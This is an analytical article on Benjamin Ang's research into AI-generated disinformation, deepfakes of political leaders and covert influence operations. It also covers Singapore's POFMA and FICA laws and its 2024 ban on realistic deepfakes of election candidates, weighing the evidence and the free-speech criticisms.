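# Benjamin Ang on AI-generated disinformation, deepfakes and threats to elections

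## Who Benjamin Ang is and what he has written

Benjamin Ang is a lawyer and security researcher who heads the Centre of Excellence for National Security in Singapore. The centre is part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University. Ang writes about cybersecurity, foreign interference and online falsehoods. Since 2024 he has written several times about how people use artificial intelligence to impersonate political leaders, run covert propaganda and make misleading videos for a dollar or two, and about what a small country with four official languages can do in response. The question was pressing in Singapore because Parliament banned deepfakes of election candidates in 2024 and the country held a general election in 2025.

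According to RSIS, Ang studied law at the National University of Singapore, then business and information systems at Boston University. He argued commercial cases as a litigator, ran the IT side of a large Singapore law firm and taught data privacy and digital forensics at a polytechnic. He testified before the parliamentary Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods, whose inquiry preceded Singapore's main law on false statements online, and before a United Nations working group on cybersecurity. At RSIS he also heads Digital Impact Research, a network of the school's experts on technology, and leads a team on emerging technologies. He is also co-chief data officer of AI Singapore, the national AI programme. He was still deputy head of the centre in October 2021, according to RSIS's *Deep Dive Into DeepFakes* (2021). CNA's *Benjamin Ang on Singapore's cyber strategy* (2026), an interview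 the Singapore broadcaster published on 13 October, identifies him as the centre's head.

### The centre and its commentaries

RSIS established the centre on 1 April 2006. Its researchers work on cybersecurity, disinformation, "hybrid threats" (hostile acts short of open war), social resilience and emerging technologies, according to RSIS's *CENS' Role in National Security*. They publish policy reports, hold workshops and try to raise public awareness of security issues.

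HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, wrote in an undated notice that the centre works closely with the National Security Coordination Secretariat, a unit of the Prime Minister's Office. This connection is relevant to Ang's assessments of Singapore's laws, which are usually favourable, but it is not evidence that officials shape his conclusions. He has also pointed out gaps in those laws.

Most of what Ang has published on AI and falsehoods is in RSIS Commentaries, which are articles of a few pages on current policy questions. Each one carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not the official position of RSIS. The format leaves little room to explain methods, and the evidence for Ang's factual claims is usually in a longer policy report, a technical note or a news story he links to.

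### Five terms

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. ChatGPT, a familiar example, can write a news article from a one-line instruction. An example closer to Ang's work is Alamak.io, a website that presented itself as a Singapore news outlet. ContentAsia reported that Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, concluded that AI tools had probably written most of the site's articles.

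A deepfake is realistic video, audio or imagery, made or altered digitally, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Hao Li, a computer scientist whose company builds AI avatars, explained face-swapping deepfakes in the CNA article *Deep dive into deepfakes* (2021). A developer trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to change whose face appears in each frame of a video while keeping the expression, pose and lighting. CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) describes recent clips that use the likeness of the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba to mix praise of Singapore with falsehoods about it. The clips had drawn more than a million views by July 2026.

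Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. When people pass on the same content in good faith, it is misinformation. Singapore's Elections Department (ELD) also includes intent to mislead in its definition. In November 2026, CNA's *Why Singapore is a prime target for disinformation campaigns* (2026) examined a typical example, a claim about a secret meeting with Singapore's ambassador to Indonesia that never took place. Disinformation does not require a deepfake, because an invented presenter can read out a falsehood without impersonating anyone. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) counted about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia.

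An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour in a target population. In a September 2024 RSIS commentary, Ang and his RSIS colleague Muhammad Faizal give the example of a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned the previous month. The accounts had been used to write socially divisive articles about the US presidential campaign for websites and social media. OpenAI judged that the operation was probably linked to Iran.

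Singapore uses the term "hostile information campaign" for an influence operation directed against a country's interests or cohesion. Ang and Dymples Leong, a researcher at his centre, describe a hypothetical one in RSIS's *How a Network of Inauthentic Websites Could Be a Threat to Singapore* (2024). A foreign actor sets up dozens of websites that look like independent news outlets and fills them with harmless lifestyle stories. During an election campaign or a diplomatic dispute, it plants the same false story on all of them, and readers take the repetition for confirmation. The centre found such networks but detected no use of them in a campaign against Singapore.

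### The writings, in order

Six commentaries carry most of Ang's account of AI and falsehoods:

- 23 July 2024, with Muhammad Faizal: *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence*. Deepfakes of political leaders, combined with cyberattacks, threaten a country's defence as well as its elections.
- 6 September 2024, with Faizal: *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations*. Generative AI puts influence operations within reach of weaker actors, so the members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, should share more information about them.
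- 18 October 2024, with Xue Zhang: *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?*. A survey of the public suggests that Singapore's law on online falsehoods works, though AI makes its task harder.
- 23 October 2024, with Dymples Leong: *How a Network of Inauthentic Websites Could Be a Threat to Singapore*. Fake news outlets that look harmless can serve as a reserve for later campaigns.
- 5 June 2025, with Leong: *Blocked but Not Gone*. The operators of one blocked website appear to have opened another within days.
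- 11 March 2026, alone: *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is in English and Social Media Isn’t*. AI-made Chinese-language videos about Singapore escape monitors and fact-checkers who work mainly in English. The Straits Times, the country's main English-language daily, ran the piece first, on 26 February 2026.

Ang wrote two of the articles with Faizal, who works on regional security at another institute within RSIS. These articles cover war, diplomacy and cooperation between defence ministries, and compile cases that other people had already reported. The other four cover Singapore's laws, websites and languages, and draw more on the centre's own research.

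RSIS also lists two policy reports under Ang's name, both dated 25 October 2024. *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* examines groups of websites that pose as separate outlets but share a single operator. The other report (RSIS, 2024) covers sites that present themselves as local lifestyle or current affairs pages, and their implications for media literacy. Ang has since written on a wider range of subjects. In August 2025 he and Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano published a report on data protection and AI governance in ASEAN, and in January 2026 his *Artificial Intelligence, Cybercrime, and the Reassessment of Security* appeared in an RSIS series. By May 2026 he was writing about nuclear power for data centres. He was also working on falsehoods well before generative AI, writing a commentary on fake news and the role of the state in February 2017 and co-editing books on disinformation in 2019 and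 2020.

Of this work, the research on websites is the most concrete. In 2025, Leong and Ang examined links between two sites, Alamak.io and Asianews.io. On 22 October 2024, the Ministry of Home Affairs had identified Alamak.io and nine other sites as possible vehicles for hostile information campaigns, and the authorities ordered internet providers to block them. Somebody created Asianews.io three days later, though its oldest article was dated 30 March 2023. Leong and Ang found that both sites shared an IP address with the domain of a Russian communications agency and used the same account number for Yandex Metrika, a service that counts web traffic. Articles by the Russian ambassador to Singapore appeared on both sites in what looked like the same form.

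A shared IP address proves little by itself, because hosting companies put many unrelated customers on one machine. A shared analytics account is much harder to explain unless the same people run both sites, so the case for a common operator is good. There is little evidence of hostile intent, and Leong and Ang do not insist on it. They found nothing on Asianews.io that looked hostile to Singapore or broke its laws. They say the government's block apparently stopped the operators from targeting Singapore directly. That seems generous, because the new site still carried Singapore news and people in Singapore could open it on the day the commentary came out, as CNA's *Russia-linked website evades Singapore government blocking with new branding, study finds* noted.

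### Comments to the press

Reporters have cited Ang on deepfakes since at least 2021. In *Deep dive into deepfakes*, published on 22 October 2021, CNA paraphrased him in one sentence as saying that some states use the technology to disrupt a target across the political spectrum. CNA attributed the point to an earlier conversation in which he had cited research on national security.

Berita Mediacorp, a Malay-language news service, also quoted him on 24 April 2024 in an article about extortion letters to members of parliament that contained crude deepfakes, according to RSIS's *Deepfakes in MPs’ Extortion Letters were Low-Quality and Black-and-White, Says Lawmaker* (2024). CNA quoted him on 1 June in a long feature on online threats ahead of an election, according to RSIS's *As a Crucial Election Looms* (2024). CNA's June 2025 article on the Asianews.io findings took its quotation from Ang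 and Leong word for word from their commentary, so it is not a separate statement of his views.

### POFMA and FICA

Ang refers to two laws throughout his writing. One is the 2019 Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, or POFMA, which lets ministers act against false statements of fact that harm the public interest. They usually issue a correction direction, which leaves the falsehood online but requires a link to the facts beside it, as Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* explains. Stronger orders can disable a post or block access to a site.

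The government has used the stronger orders sparingly. In the law's first year, the office that administers it took 72 actions, according to RSIS's *Has POFMA Been Effective in Dealing with Fake News* (2020). Sixty-four were corrections of various kinds, three disabled content and one blocked access. By the end of June 2024, the office had handled 66 cases and issued 114 correction directions, according to Ang and Zhang. Critics have objected since the law was proposed that it gives the government a means to curb speech. The low number of blocking orders does not answer that objection, because a minister still makes the initial decision about what is false.

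Ang and Zhang defend POFMA with a 2023 survey by the centre, which received 1,004 responses. More than half of respondents agreed that the law was effective in preventing falsehoods from spreading, but only slightly more than a third thought it stopped people from creating them. The researchers also presented ten cases, and in each, over 80 per cent said they believed the official clarification rather than the original post. This result is the most useful because it suggests that a correction persuades most people who see it. The other answers are opinions about the law and do not measure how far any falsehood travelled before or after a correction. Ang and Zhang go further than their data when they conclude that POFMA is "fit for purpose".

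The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021, or FICA, targets covert foreign meddling in Singapore's politics, whether or not the content is false. It lets the government act against online content and accounts that are part of a hostile information campaign, for instance by preventing people in Singapore from viewing them. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), told Parliament in March 2026 that these powers extend to AI-generated material.

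Neither law covers every case that worries Ang. In October 2024, he and Leong observed that FICA did not then cover fake news sites that had not yet done anything hostile, and suggested that it might need updating. The government had blocked the ten sites under the Broadcasting Act instead. It used that act again in April 2026 to block another six, as Mothership reported in *6 fake 'S'pore news' websites operated by foreign actors blocked by govt* (2026).

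The Chinese-language videos in his 2026 commentary are even harder to act against. Ang describes them as sensational and misleading but "not explicitly illegal", and he says their makers may want advertising revenue, or an audience to defraud later, as much as political influence. The government did block 14 posts in July 2026, most of them in Chinese, which suggested that Indians were overrunning Singapore, as Hamzah (2026) reports in *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space*. A minister has much less to act on when a video announces "turmoil" in the cabinet without making a checkable claim, and nobody has traced the channel's owner.

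## How AI-made falsehoods cause harm, in Ang's account

In his commentaries, Ang argues from cases that involve four fairly different kinds of harm. Someone can fake a leader's voice and face. A government or a hired firm can use a chatbot to write its propaganda. People who may care only about advertising money can produce alarming videos by the hundred. Once enough of this material is circulating, the public may stop believing genuine footage, and governments may blame the wrong country for a fake. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

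### Impersonating leaders

In December 2023, several deepfakes of public figures appeared in Singapore. Scammers used the likenesses of Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, and Lawrence Wong, then his deputy, to promote investments. The Straits Times (2023) reported that Lee warned the public on 29 December not to respond to such videos, and that nobody knew who was behind them. In their July 2024 commentary for RSIS, Ang and Faizal describe a 2023 deepfake in which Lee endorsed a cryptocurrency scheme in what looked like a television news interview. Such scams exploit Singaporeans' trust in a familiar face. They make money even if only a few viewers send any, and those viewers bear the losses.

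In two fake videos dated 21 and 25 June 2024, Lee instead appeared to comment on relations between the United States and China and on the South China Sea. TikTok users played them more than 190,000 times before the videos came down, according to *インシデント 988*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Lee, by then senior minister, warned about them on 27 June and said their makers had "malicious intent".

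Ang and Faizal treat the second pair as a security matter because foreigners might believe the videos. Most Singaporeans have listened to Lee for decades and have some chance of noticing that he sounds wrong. A foreigner unfamiliar with him may take a clip for a statement of Singapore's position and come to distrust the country. That would harm a small state that wants to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. But Ang and Faizal base this argument entirely on the videos' content. They do not identify who made the 2024 clips or point to a foreign official or a foreign public that was deceived.

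It is also hard to say whether either type of fake is becoming more common. Home affairs minister Shanmugam told Parliament, in *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures*, that the police do not count reports of deepfake impersonation and that a forensic examination may not settle whether anyone used AI.

The wartime cases in the same commentary are more alarming. Early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into a Ukrainian news website and posted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. They also circulated it on social media. The break-in gave the fake the credibility of a news outlet that Ukrainians already read, which an anonymous account could not have done. Ang and Faizal worry most about this use of a cyberattack to deliver a deepfake. The case is good evidence that attackers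 will try this, but rather weak evidence that it works, because Ang and Faizal report no soldiers who laid down their arms over the video, and Ukrainians soon exposed it and took it down.

Some impersonations can cause harm without being circulated, because the one official they target might disclose something or make a promise before realising the mistake. Ang and Faizal mention someone who posed as the mayor of Kyiv on video calls with the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna, and someone who posed as Petro Poroshenko, a former Ukrainian president, on a call to David Cameron, then the British foreign secretary.

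Ang and Faizal's Southeast Asian example is a fake audio recording of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines ordering his armed forces to respond to Chinese attacks in the South China Sea. They say social media users shared it in May 2024, and they argue that it could have raised tensions enough to cause an unintended conflict. For that to happen, a Filipino commander would have to act on the recording, or a Chinese commander prepare for an attack because of it, before the Philippine government could deny it. Commanders do not normally take orders from social media, so public anger and some diplomatic trouble seem likelier. The danger would be greater during a clash at sea, when a commander might have only minutes to check the recording and decide what to do.

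### Cheap content for influence operations

A forger can impersonate a leader with one convincing clip, but an influence operation usually needs a lot of ordinary text every day, in good English or Spanish, which used to take a staff of writers. In their September 2024 commentary for RSIS, Ang and Faizal compare commercial generative AI with commercial drones, which gave weaker armed forces a kind of air power they could not otherwise afford. They argue that chatbots give weaker states and groups more "information power" against major cyber powers.

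Their main example is a set of Iran-linked ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators used ChatGPT to write long articles for five websites, some posing as progressive American news outlets and some as conservative ones. They also used it to write short comments for about a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram, sometimes by rewording other users' comments. The operators attacked both presidential candidates and mixed in posts about fashion and beauty, perhaps to make the accounts look real.

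Most of the posts that OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments, and the company saw no sign of people sharing the articles on social media. It placed the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of impact from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Category 2 means that an operation is active on several platforms, with no evidence of real people picking up its content or sharing it widely. Ang and Faizal don't mention the operation's limited reach in their commentary, although OpenAI put it near the top of the announcement they cite.

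OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier. Its report *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, and rated none of them above Category 2. The Iranian one was a separate group that used ChatGPT to write and translate articles for its own website. AI helped all five produce more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have produced alone, but none had gained a substantial audience.

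OpenAI has an interest in reporting that people who misuse its product achieve little, and it can only describe the operations it caught. But it published the web addresses and examples of the posts, so others could check its work. The findings also show a weakness in the drone comparison. Unlike a cheap drone, which flies to its target, a cheap article still needs readers, and AI had done little to help attract them in 2024.

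The Iranian operation did continue, however. OpenAI again banned accounts associated with it the following year, according to the company's *STORM-2035* (2025). This time the users wrote their prompts in Persian and had ChatGPT produce batches of short comments about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics. The operators also seem to have cared about their reputation. In 2024, one user asked for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved that Iranian cyber operations were more effective than Russian or Chinese ones, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024).

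Ang and Faizal argue that propaganda in the United States can affect Southeast Asia. It widens divisions in American society, and those divisions affect US foreign and defence policy. Other major powers adjust their own forces in response, and the region has to live with the result. Each step is possible, but the Iranian operation did not widen those divisions, because so few Americans saw its work.

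The commentary mentions a better example only briefly. A group linked to North Korea, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, used AI tools to identify experts and organisations working on defence in the Asia-Pacific. Such a list helps attackers decide whom to target with deceptive emails. This threat is already in the region and does not depend on attracting an audience.

Ang and Faizal also write that OpenAI revealed "Israel" had used ChatGPT to produce deceptive content praising Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) made a narrower finding, identifying the operator as STOIC, a private Israeli firm that manages political campaigns. STOIC's fake accounts praised Israel and criticised pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities, but they also praised an Israeli trade union federation and attacked India's ruling party, which looks more like work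 for several clients than Israeli foreign policy. The accounts attracted almost no response except from one another, and the one video on the campaign's YouTube channel had no views.

The Israeli state may well have been one of the firm's clients. In early June 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had funded the campaign, which the minister, Amichai Chikli, denied (Huo, 2024, *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers*). The newspaper said it had verified the connection with four current and former members of the ministry and with documents, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also carried. That is substantial evidence, so Ang and Faizal may be right about who was behind the posts. But their commentary omits the firm, and the evidence came from reporters rather than from OpenAI.

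### Chinese-language video by the hundred

By early 2026, AI had made video cheap to produce, as well as text. In the commentary he wrote alone that year, Ang describes how creators mass-produce Chinese-language videos about Singapore. A creator uses a generative AI tool, such as China's DeepSeek or Ernie, to write a script. Software then reads the script aloud in a synthetic voice, adds captions and edits in matching visuals, often stock video or old television footage. Other channels feature a single influencer talking to the camera. Ang's team found that both kinds of channel often used the same script word for word.

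Shared scripts could mean that one organisation supplies all the channels, or that creators copy whatever is doing well. Tang and Wikström, communication researchers at Queensland University of Technology, found that people who make AI content for a living use AI to recirculate viral videos across countries and platforms.

Ang puts the cost of a 20-minute video at US$1 to US$2 and credits unnamed "researchers". The same figure appeared three weeks before his article, in a 5 February report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's Chinese-language daily. Fawzi (2026), an opposition member of parliament, quoted the newspaper's figure in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On AI and Media Literacy*, saying the cost was "reportedly" one to two US dollars but not who had worked it out. The newspaper had interviewed Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS), but NUS Computing's summary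 of the report, *Fabricating Political Upheaval in Singapore*, does not attribute any cost estimate to him. The figure can therefore be traced to a newspaper, but not to a named researcher or a method.

The figure is still believable for a video made from old footage and a synthetic voice. Tung described much the same automated sequence on Singapore television in April, according to NUS Computing's *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore*. The price presumably excludes the operator's time and the work of replacing channels that YouTube deletes.

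CNA's reporters examined nearly 300 such videos from more than 30 YouTube channels over three weeks and found that seven in ten attacked Wong, now prime minister (*Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*). At Ang's price, the whole set would have cost at most about US$600 if each ran for 20 minutes. Some portrayed Lee as about to remove Wong from office, and others portrayed a Chinese port as driving Singapore into economic collapse, according to Malay Mail (2026). In fact, Singapore's port had just handled a record 44.66 million containers in a year. The channels added hashtags about Singapore and Wong so that people searching YouTube in Chinese for ordinary news would find the videos.

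It is unclear who believed any of this. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in March that people living in Singapore would see that the storylines were made up. It gave that as one reason for not using POFMA, along with YouTube's removal of most of the videos. Ang is less confident about residents who get their news mainly in Chinese, since fact-checks in English may never reach them. The ministry cited no survey, and Ang has no evidence that viewers were persuaded. Many viewers may have been outside Singapore, since the subtitles were in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, not the simplified ones used in Singapore.

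Later counts were larger, but they have the same limitation. The roughly 500 misleading TikTok videos that CNA counted in July 2026 drew more than 3 million views. Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) reports that the full collection was over 550 videos from at least 30 accounts, and that almost all of them featured women created or altered by AI. The accounts reused voices and scripts, so that many different people seemed to be talking about the same thing. The fake Jack Ma videos, of which CNA counted about 260, drew more than 1 million views.

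These totals average only roughly 6,000 views per TikTok clip and 4,000 per fake Jack Ma video, and a TikTok view may last just a second or two. Experts also suggested to CNA that bots might explain the millions of views on the YouTube videos about Wong. Even people who watch a whole clip may not believe it.

Disbelief may not protect people much, though. Discussing the Jack Ma videos with CNA, Tung said that people keep watching material they half suspect is synthetic, and that "detection does not equal rejection". Repetition may matter more than the quality of any one clip. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025) describes a study of 8,070 people in several countries, including Singapore. Those who had already seen a viral deepfake of the American celebrity Kim Kardashian on social media were more likely to believe its claim. They may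 already have differed from the other participants, so the study cannot show that exposure caused the belief. Still, the finding is a reason to take a network of repetitive accounts more seriously than its average view count would suggest.

Ang suggests politics, advertising and later fraud as motives, and the evidence is strongest for advertising. Industry observers told Kok and Yew (2026), in *Inside China's traffic-driven self-media commentary industry that turns clicks into yuan*, that China's independent creators work mainly for commercial reasons and see sensational stories about foreign countries as low-risk and high-reward. A Chinese influencer told Tang and Wikström that the home market for short video was nearly saturated, so creators had to look for viewers on foreign platforms. The YouTube channels in CNA's study also attacked other countries' leaders, which fits the pursuit of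 views. On fraud, Tung warned that some of the videos might use invented news to promote products or services.

Some of the channels could still have a political sponsor. A sponsor could pay the same creators, and creators who want only money can still do political damage. But CNA uses the word "campaign", which implies more coordination than anyone has demonstrated.

The 14 posts about Indians in Singapore raise the same difficulty. The government blocked them in June 2026, according to *Disinformation campaigns out of China*, Zachariah's (2026) introduction to a podcast on which Ang was a guest. Goh Pei Ming, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament on 7 July that the content had probably originated on a platform based in China. He said there was no evidence so far that any particular government or organisation had coordinated it, as Hamzah reports. As far as anyone has said,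 the posts also made little use of AI. They used selected pictures of crowded streets in Little India and of Indian devotees at a religious festival, and their makers could have produced them with a phone. They are the only posts among the 2026 cases that the government blocked.

Such claims can also spread well beyond the accounts that start them. On 30 November 2026, CNA's *Distorted 'facts', personal attacks* reported on more than 180 videos from CTi News, a Taiwanese outlet, that recycled inaccurate or unsupported claims from Chinese social media or twisted real events. An established news brand can give a rumour the audience and respectability that the Iranian websites never gained, so for Ang's argument, coverage by such an outlet is more worrying than another million views on TikTok.

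### Doubting real footage and blaming the wrong state

Deepfakes can do harm even when nobody believes them. Ang and Faizal note in the September 2024 RSIS commentary that growing distrust and poor digital literacy could lead people to mistake genuine content for a deepfake, especially as detection tools cannot reliably tell the two apart. Such mistakes would weaken the usual remedy for an impersonation, in which the real leader denies it on camera.

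Carol Soon, a researcher at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, makes a related point about dishonest politicians. Once voters know that convincing fakes exist, a candidate embarrassed by a real recording can call it a fake, without making anything or paying anyone. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Soon's example, in Chin (2024), *Bill to combat deepfakes during election timely despite challenges*, is a video with compromising images of a candidate in a recent Turkish election. She says the video was real but was dismissed as a deepfake. Ang and Faizal's commentaries do not make this argument, but it follows from theirs. No politician has tried this tactic in any of the Singapore cases.

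Governments can make a similar mistake about who is responsible. In the July 2024 RSIS commentary, Ang and Faizal point out that cyberattacks and information operations are difficult to trace, so a third party could use them to set two states against each other. With the fake Marcos recording, for example, officials in Manila might suspect Beijing and officials in Beijing might suspect a faction in Manila, when someone else might have made it. Ang and Faizal give no example of a state that blamed the wrong country over a deepfake.

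The later cases make the warning more credible. An official who inferred a state's involvement from a post's language or the country that hosted it could easily have been wrong in the cases of STOIC, the posts about Indians and the CTi News videos.

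## Singapore's ban on deepfakes of election candidates

In October 2024, Singapore's Parliament outlawed realistic false depictions of election candidates, but only during elections. The government tabled the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill on 9 September, and government and opposition members supported it on 15 October. The law took effect on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024) entered into force*. A general election followed just over three months later.

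POFMA already allowed ministers to act against a false video, but MDDI argued in *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) that the government also needed powers aimed at deepfakes of candidates. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, later gave a practical reason in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025* (2025), saying that some people who see a falsehood never see the POFMA correction. An election leaves little time to reach them. Singapore requires only nine days of official campaigning, according to *Singapore Parliamentary Elections, 3 May 2025*, a summary by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy.

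### The four conditions

The ban applies to content that meets all four of these conditions, which Teo set out in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024):

- It is online election advertising, or includes some. Singapore's election laws define this broadly, as online material that people could reasonably take as intended to help or harm the chances of a party or candidate. A citizen's unpaid post can count.
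- Someone generated or altered it digitally. Generative AI counts, and so do older methods such as Photoshop, dubbing and splicing.
- It depicts a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe the depiction.

A small alteration can be enough for the ban to apply. In one illustration in the Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024), an editor turns "I do not support tax increases" into "I support tax increases". In another, somebody inserts a long pause between two sentences that the candidate did say in a video. In a third, a candidate stands on a vacant plot and promises to build public housing "on this land", and somebody alters the video to show the candidate speaking at a temple.

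The realism test is also easy to meet, because only "some" people need to find the content believable. Teo said that most Singaporeans would not expect their prime minister to give investment advice on social media, but that members of parliament had all met residents who fell for such scams.

The election period runs from the issue of the Writ of Election, the order that starts an election, to the close of polling. Until nominations close, the ban protects only people who have paid their election deposit and agreed to let the Elections Department publish their names. The department updated its public list daily in 2025, as Chelvan and Chan reported in *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025* (2025). Someone who keeps a candidacy secret has no protection until nomination, when the ban extends to every candidate.

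A candidate who finds a fake can ask the Returning Officer, the official who runs the election, to act against it, but must declare that the depiction is false. Officials then check for digital manipulation. If they find it, the Returning Officer can order the person who posted the content or the platform to remove it, or order internet providers to block it in Singapore. The officer can act without a declaration if other reliable evidence shows that the depiction is false, but Teo said this would be exceptional.

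Publishing a prohibited fake carries a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. Individuals who disobey an order face the same penalties, while a social media company can be fined up to S$1 million. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration risks a fine of up to S$2,000 and the loss of the seat. This discourages candidates from using the ban to suppress a genuine but embarrassing recording.

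### What the ban reaches

Suppose someone posts a convincing AI-generated audio clip of a candidate seeming to confess to taking bribes, two days before polling. The candidate never said it, and the clip could lose the candidate votes, so it meets all four conditions. Labelling the clip as AI-generated would not exempt the person who posted it. As Teo told members in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024), viewers may miss a label, and others can remove it before passing the clip on. A person who forwards the clip to a small family chat commits no offence, because the law exempts private and domestic messages. The exemption does not cover a large Telegram group that anyone can join.

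A cartoon of the same candidate confessing is normally legal, since few viewers would mistake it for a recording of a real event. Teo also gave assurances about unrealistic memes, beauty filters and the usual campaign posters showing candidates in front of a local landmark. A cartoon with a good clone of the candidate's voice would be riskier, because the law covers audio as well as pictures and listeners might believe the voice was real even though the picture was clearly drawn.

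In April 2025, a TikTok clip showed Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, pushing aside his tombstone and rising from his grave. He had once said he would do so if the country were in trouble, as Siew recalled in *Will deepfakes impact Singapore’s GE2025 election?* (2025). The ban did not cover this clip because Lee, who died in 2015, was not a candidate, and no reasonable viewer would believe it was real. The clip also appeared before the writ of election was issued. Another clip that Siew describes from the same period is a harder case, because the ban covers resharing old material. It shows Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and the opposition politician Chee Soon Juan squaring up to each other in public. Anyone who reposted it once the two were candidates could have committed an offence if it was realistic enough.

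The ban does not cover misleading videos that appear between elections, however convincing, such as the Chinese-language videos about Wong in 2026. Two members of parliament asked for longer protection, and Teo replied that the government could not start a ban a set number of days before polling because nobody knows the date until the writ is issued. This explains why Singapore did not copy South Korea's 90-day ban, but Parliament could still have protected sitting politicians all year round. Teo's better reason was that a short ban leaves room for legitimate political debate at other times. For the rest of the year, the government planned to rely on existing laws and a code of practice for platforms.

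### Ang's view and the problem of enforcement

Ang commented on the Bill in The Straits Times on the day the government tabled it. Chin reports that he called the law "only one part of the battle". He said fighting deepfakes would also need vigilance and cooperation from the platforms where they circulate, public education about the dangers of spreading them, and a decision by each user to stop and think before sharing a video. He also said the Bill, like other laws, should "set standards of behaviour" by which society can keep order, resolve disputes and protect rights.

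This is a modest defence of the law. Ang did not predict that it would keep deepfakes out of an election, so a few deepfakes would not prove him wrong. His point about standards is harder to test, because nobody has measured whether Singaporeans became more careful about what they shared after Parliament passed the law.

Ang also mentioned the US ban on AI-generated voices in robocalls, which followed calls in January 2024 that imitated President Joe Biden and discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. According to Teo, the telecommunications company that carried the calls paid a US$1 million fine, and the man behind them faced a US$6 million fine and criminal charges. The authorities were comparatively successful in this case because both the company and the man were subject to US law.

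Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the AI Institute at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that such laws were necessary as a deterrent and a means of redress. But he warned that other countries had found them difficult to enforce, partly because malicious intent is hard to prove. Singapore's ban largely avoids that difficulty because a prosecutor needs to show only that the publisher knew or should have known that the content was election advertising, not that the publisher acted with malice. A defendant who believed the fake was real must prove that he had no reason to doubt it.

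It may still be impossible to identify an anonymous publisher, or to prosecute one abroad. In *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill* (2024), He Ting Ru, an opposition member from the Workers' Party, raised the problem of foreign campaigns. Teo answered that the ban applies to anything published in Singapore, whatever the publisher's nationality, and that FICA covers foreign interference. In such cases, the orders to platforms and internet providers matter more than the criminal penalties, because the orders can remove a fake from view even when no one knows who made it.

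But they have to do so quickly. Roy Lee, a computer scientist at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, said that how well laws like this work depends largely on timely detection and public awareness. Teo expected platforms to comply within hours of an order, but she set no deadline for the candidate to notice the fake or for officials to examine it. He also asked whether a S$1 million fine would matter to companies worth a trillion dollars. Teo replied that other Singapore laws set similar fines and that a penalty would damage a company's reputation. Damage to their reputation, or to their relations with the government, is probably a more serious threat to the largest platforms than the fine.

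### Free speech

Carol Soon, the Institute of Policy Studies researcher who had warned about the liar's dividend, called the Bill "surgical" because it narrowly defined the offence and the period it covered. She thought it balanced election integrity against harmless uses of generative AI, such as entertainment and education.

Kirsten Han, an activist who had received two POFMA orders, objected while the government was still considering a ban. Han argued that giving the state more power is not the answer to every problem, and that people should instead learn to judge sources and debate openly. A legal critique in Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, called the ban an "all-or-nothing approach". Earlier laws against falsehoods applied only when a falsehood was likely to cause some harm, which left room to weigh free expression against the public interest, but a blanket ban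 removes that step.

The critique's claim that every deepfake in an election is now unlawful is too broad, since the ban leaves out cartoons, obvious parody and deepfakes of people who are not candidates. But the critique is right that the new offence has no test of harm, so even a flattering fake is illegal. Teo justified this by arguing that whatever helps one candidate must hurt another and that officials should not have to judge which fakes are favourable.

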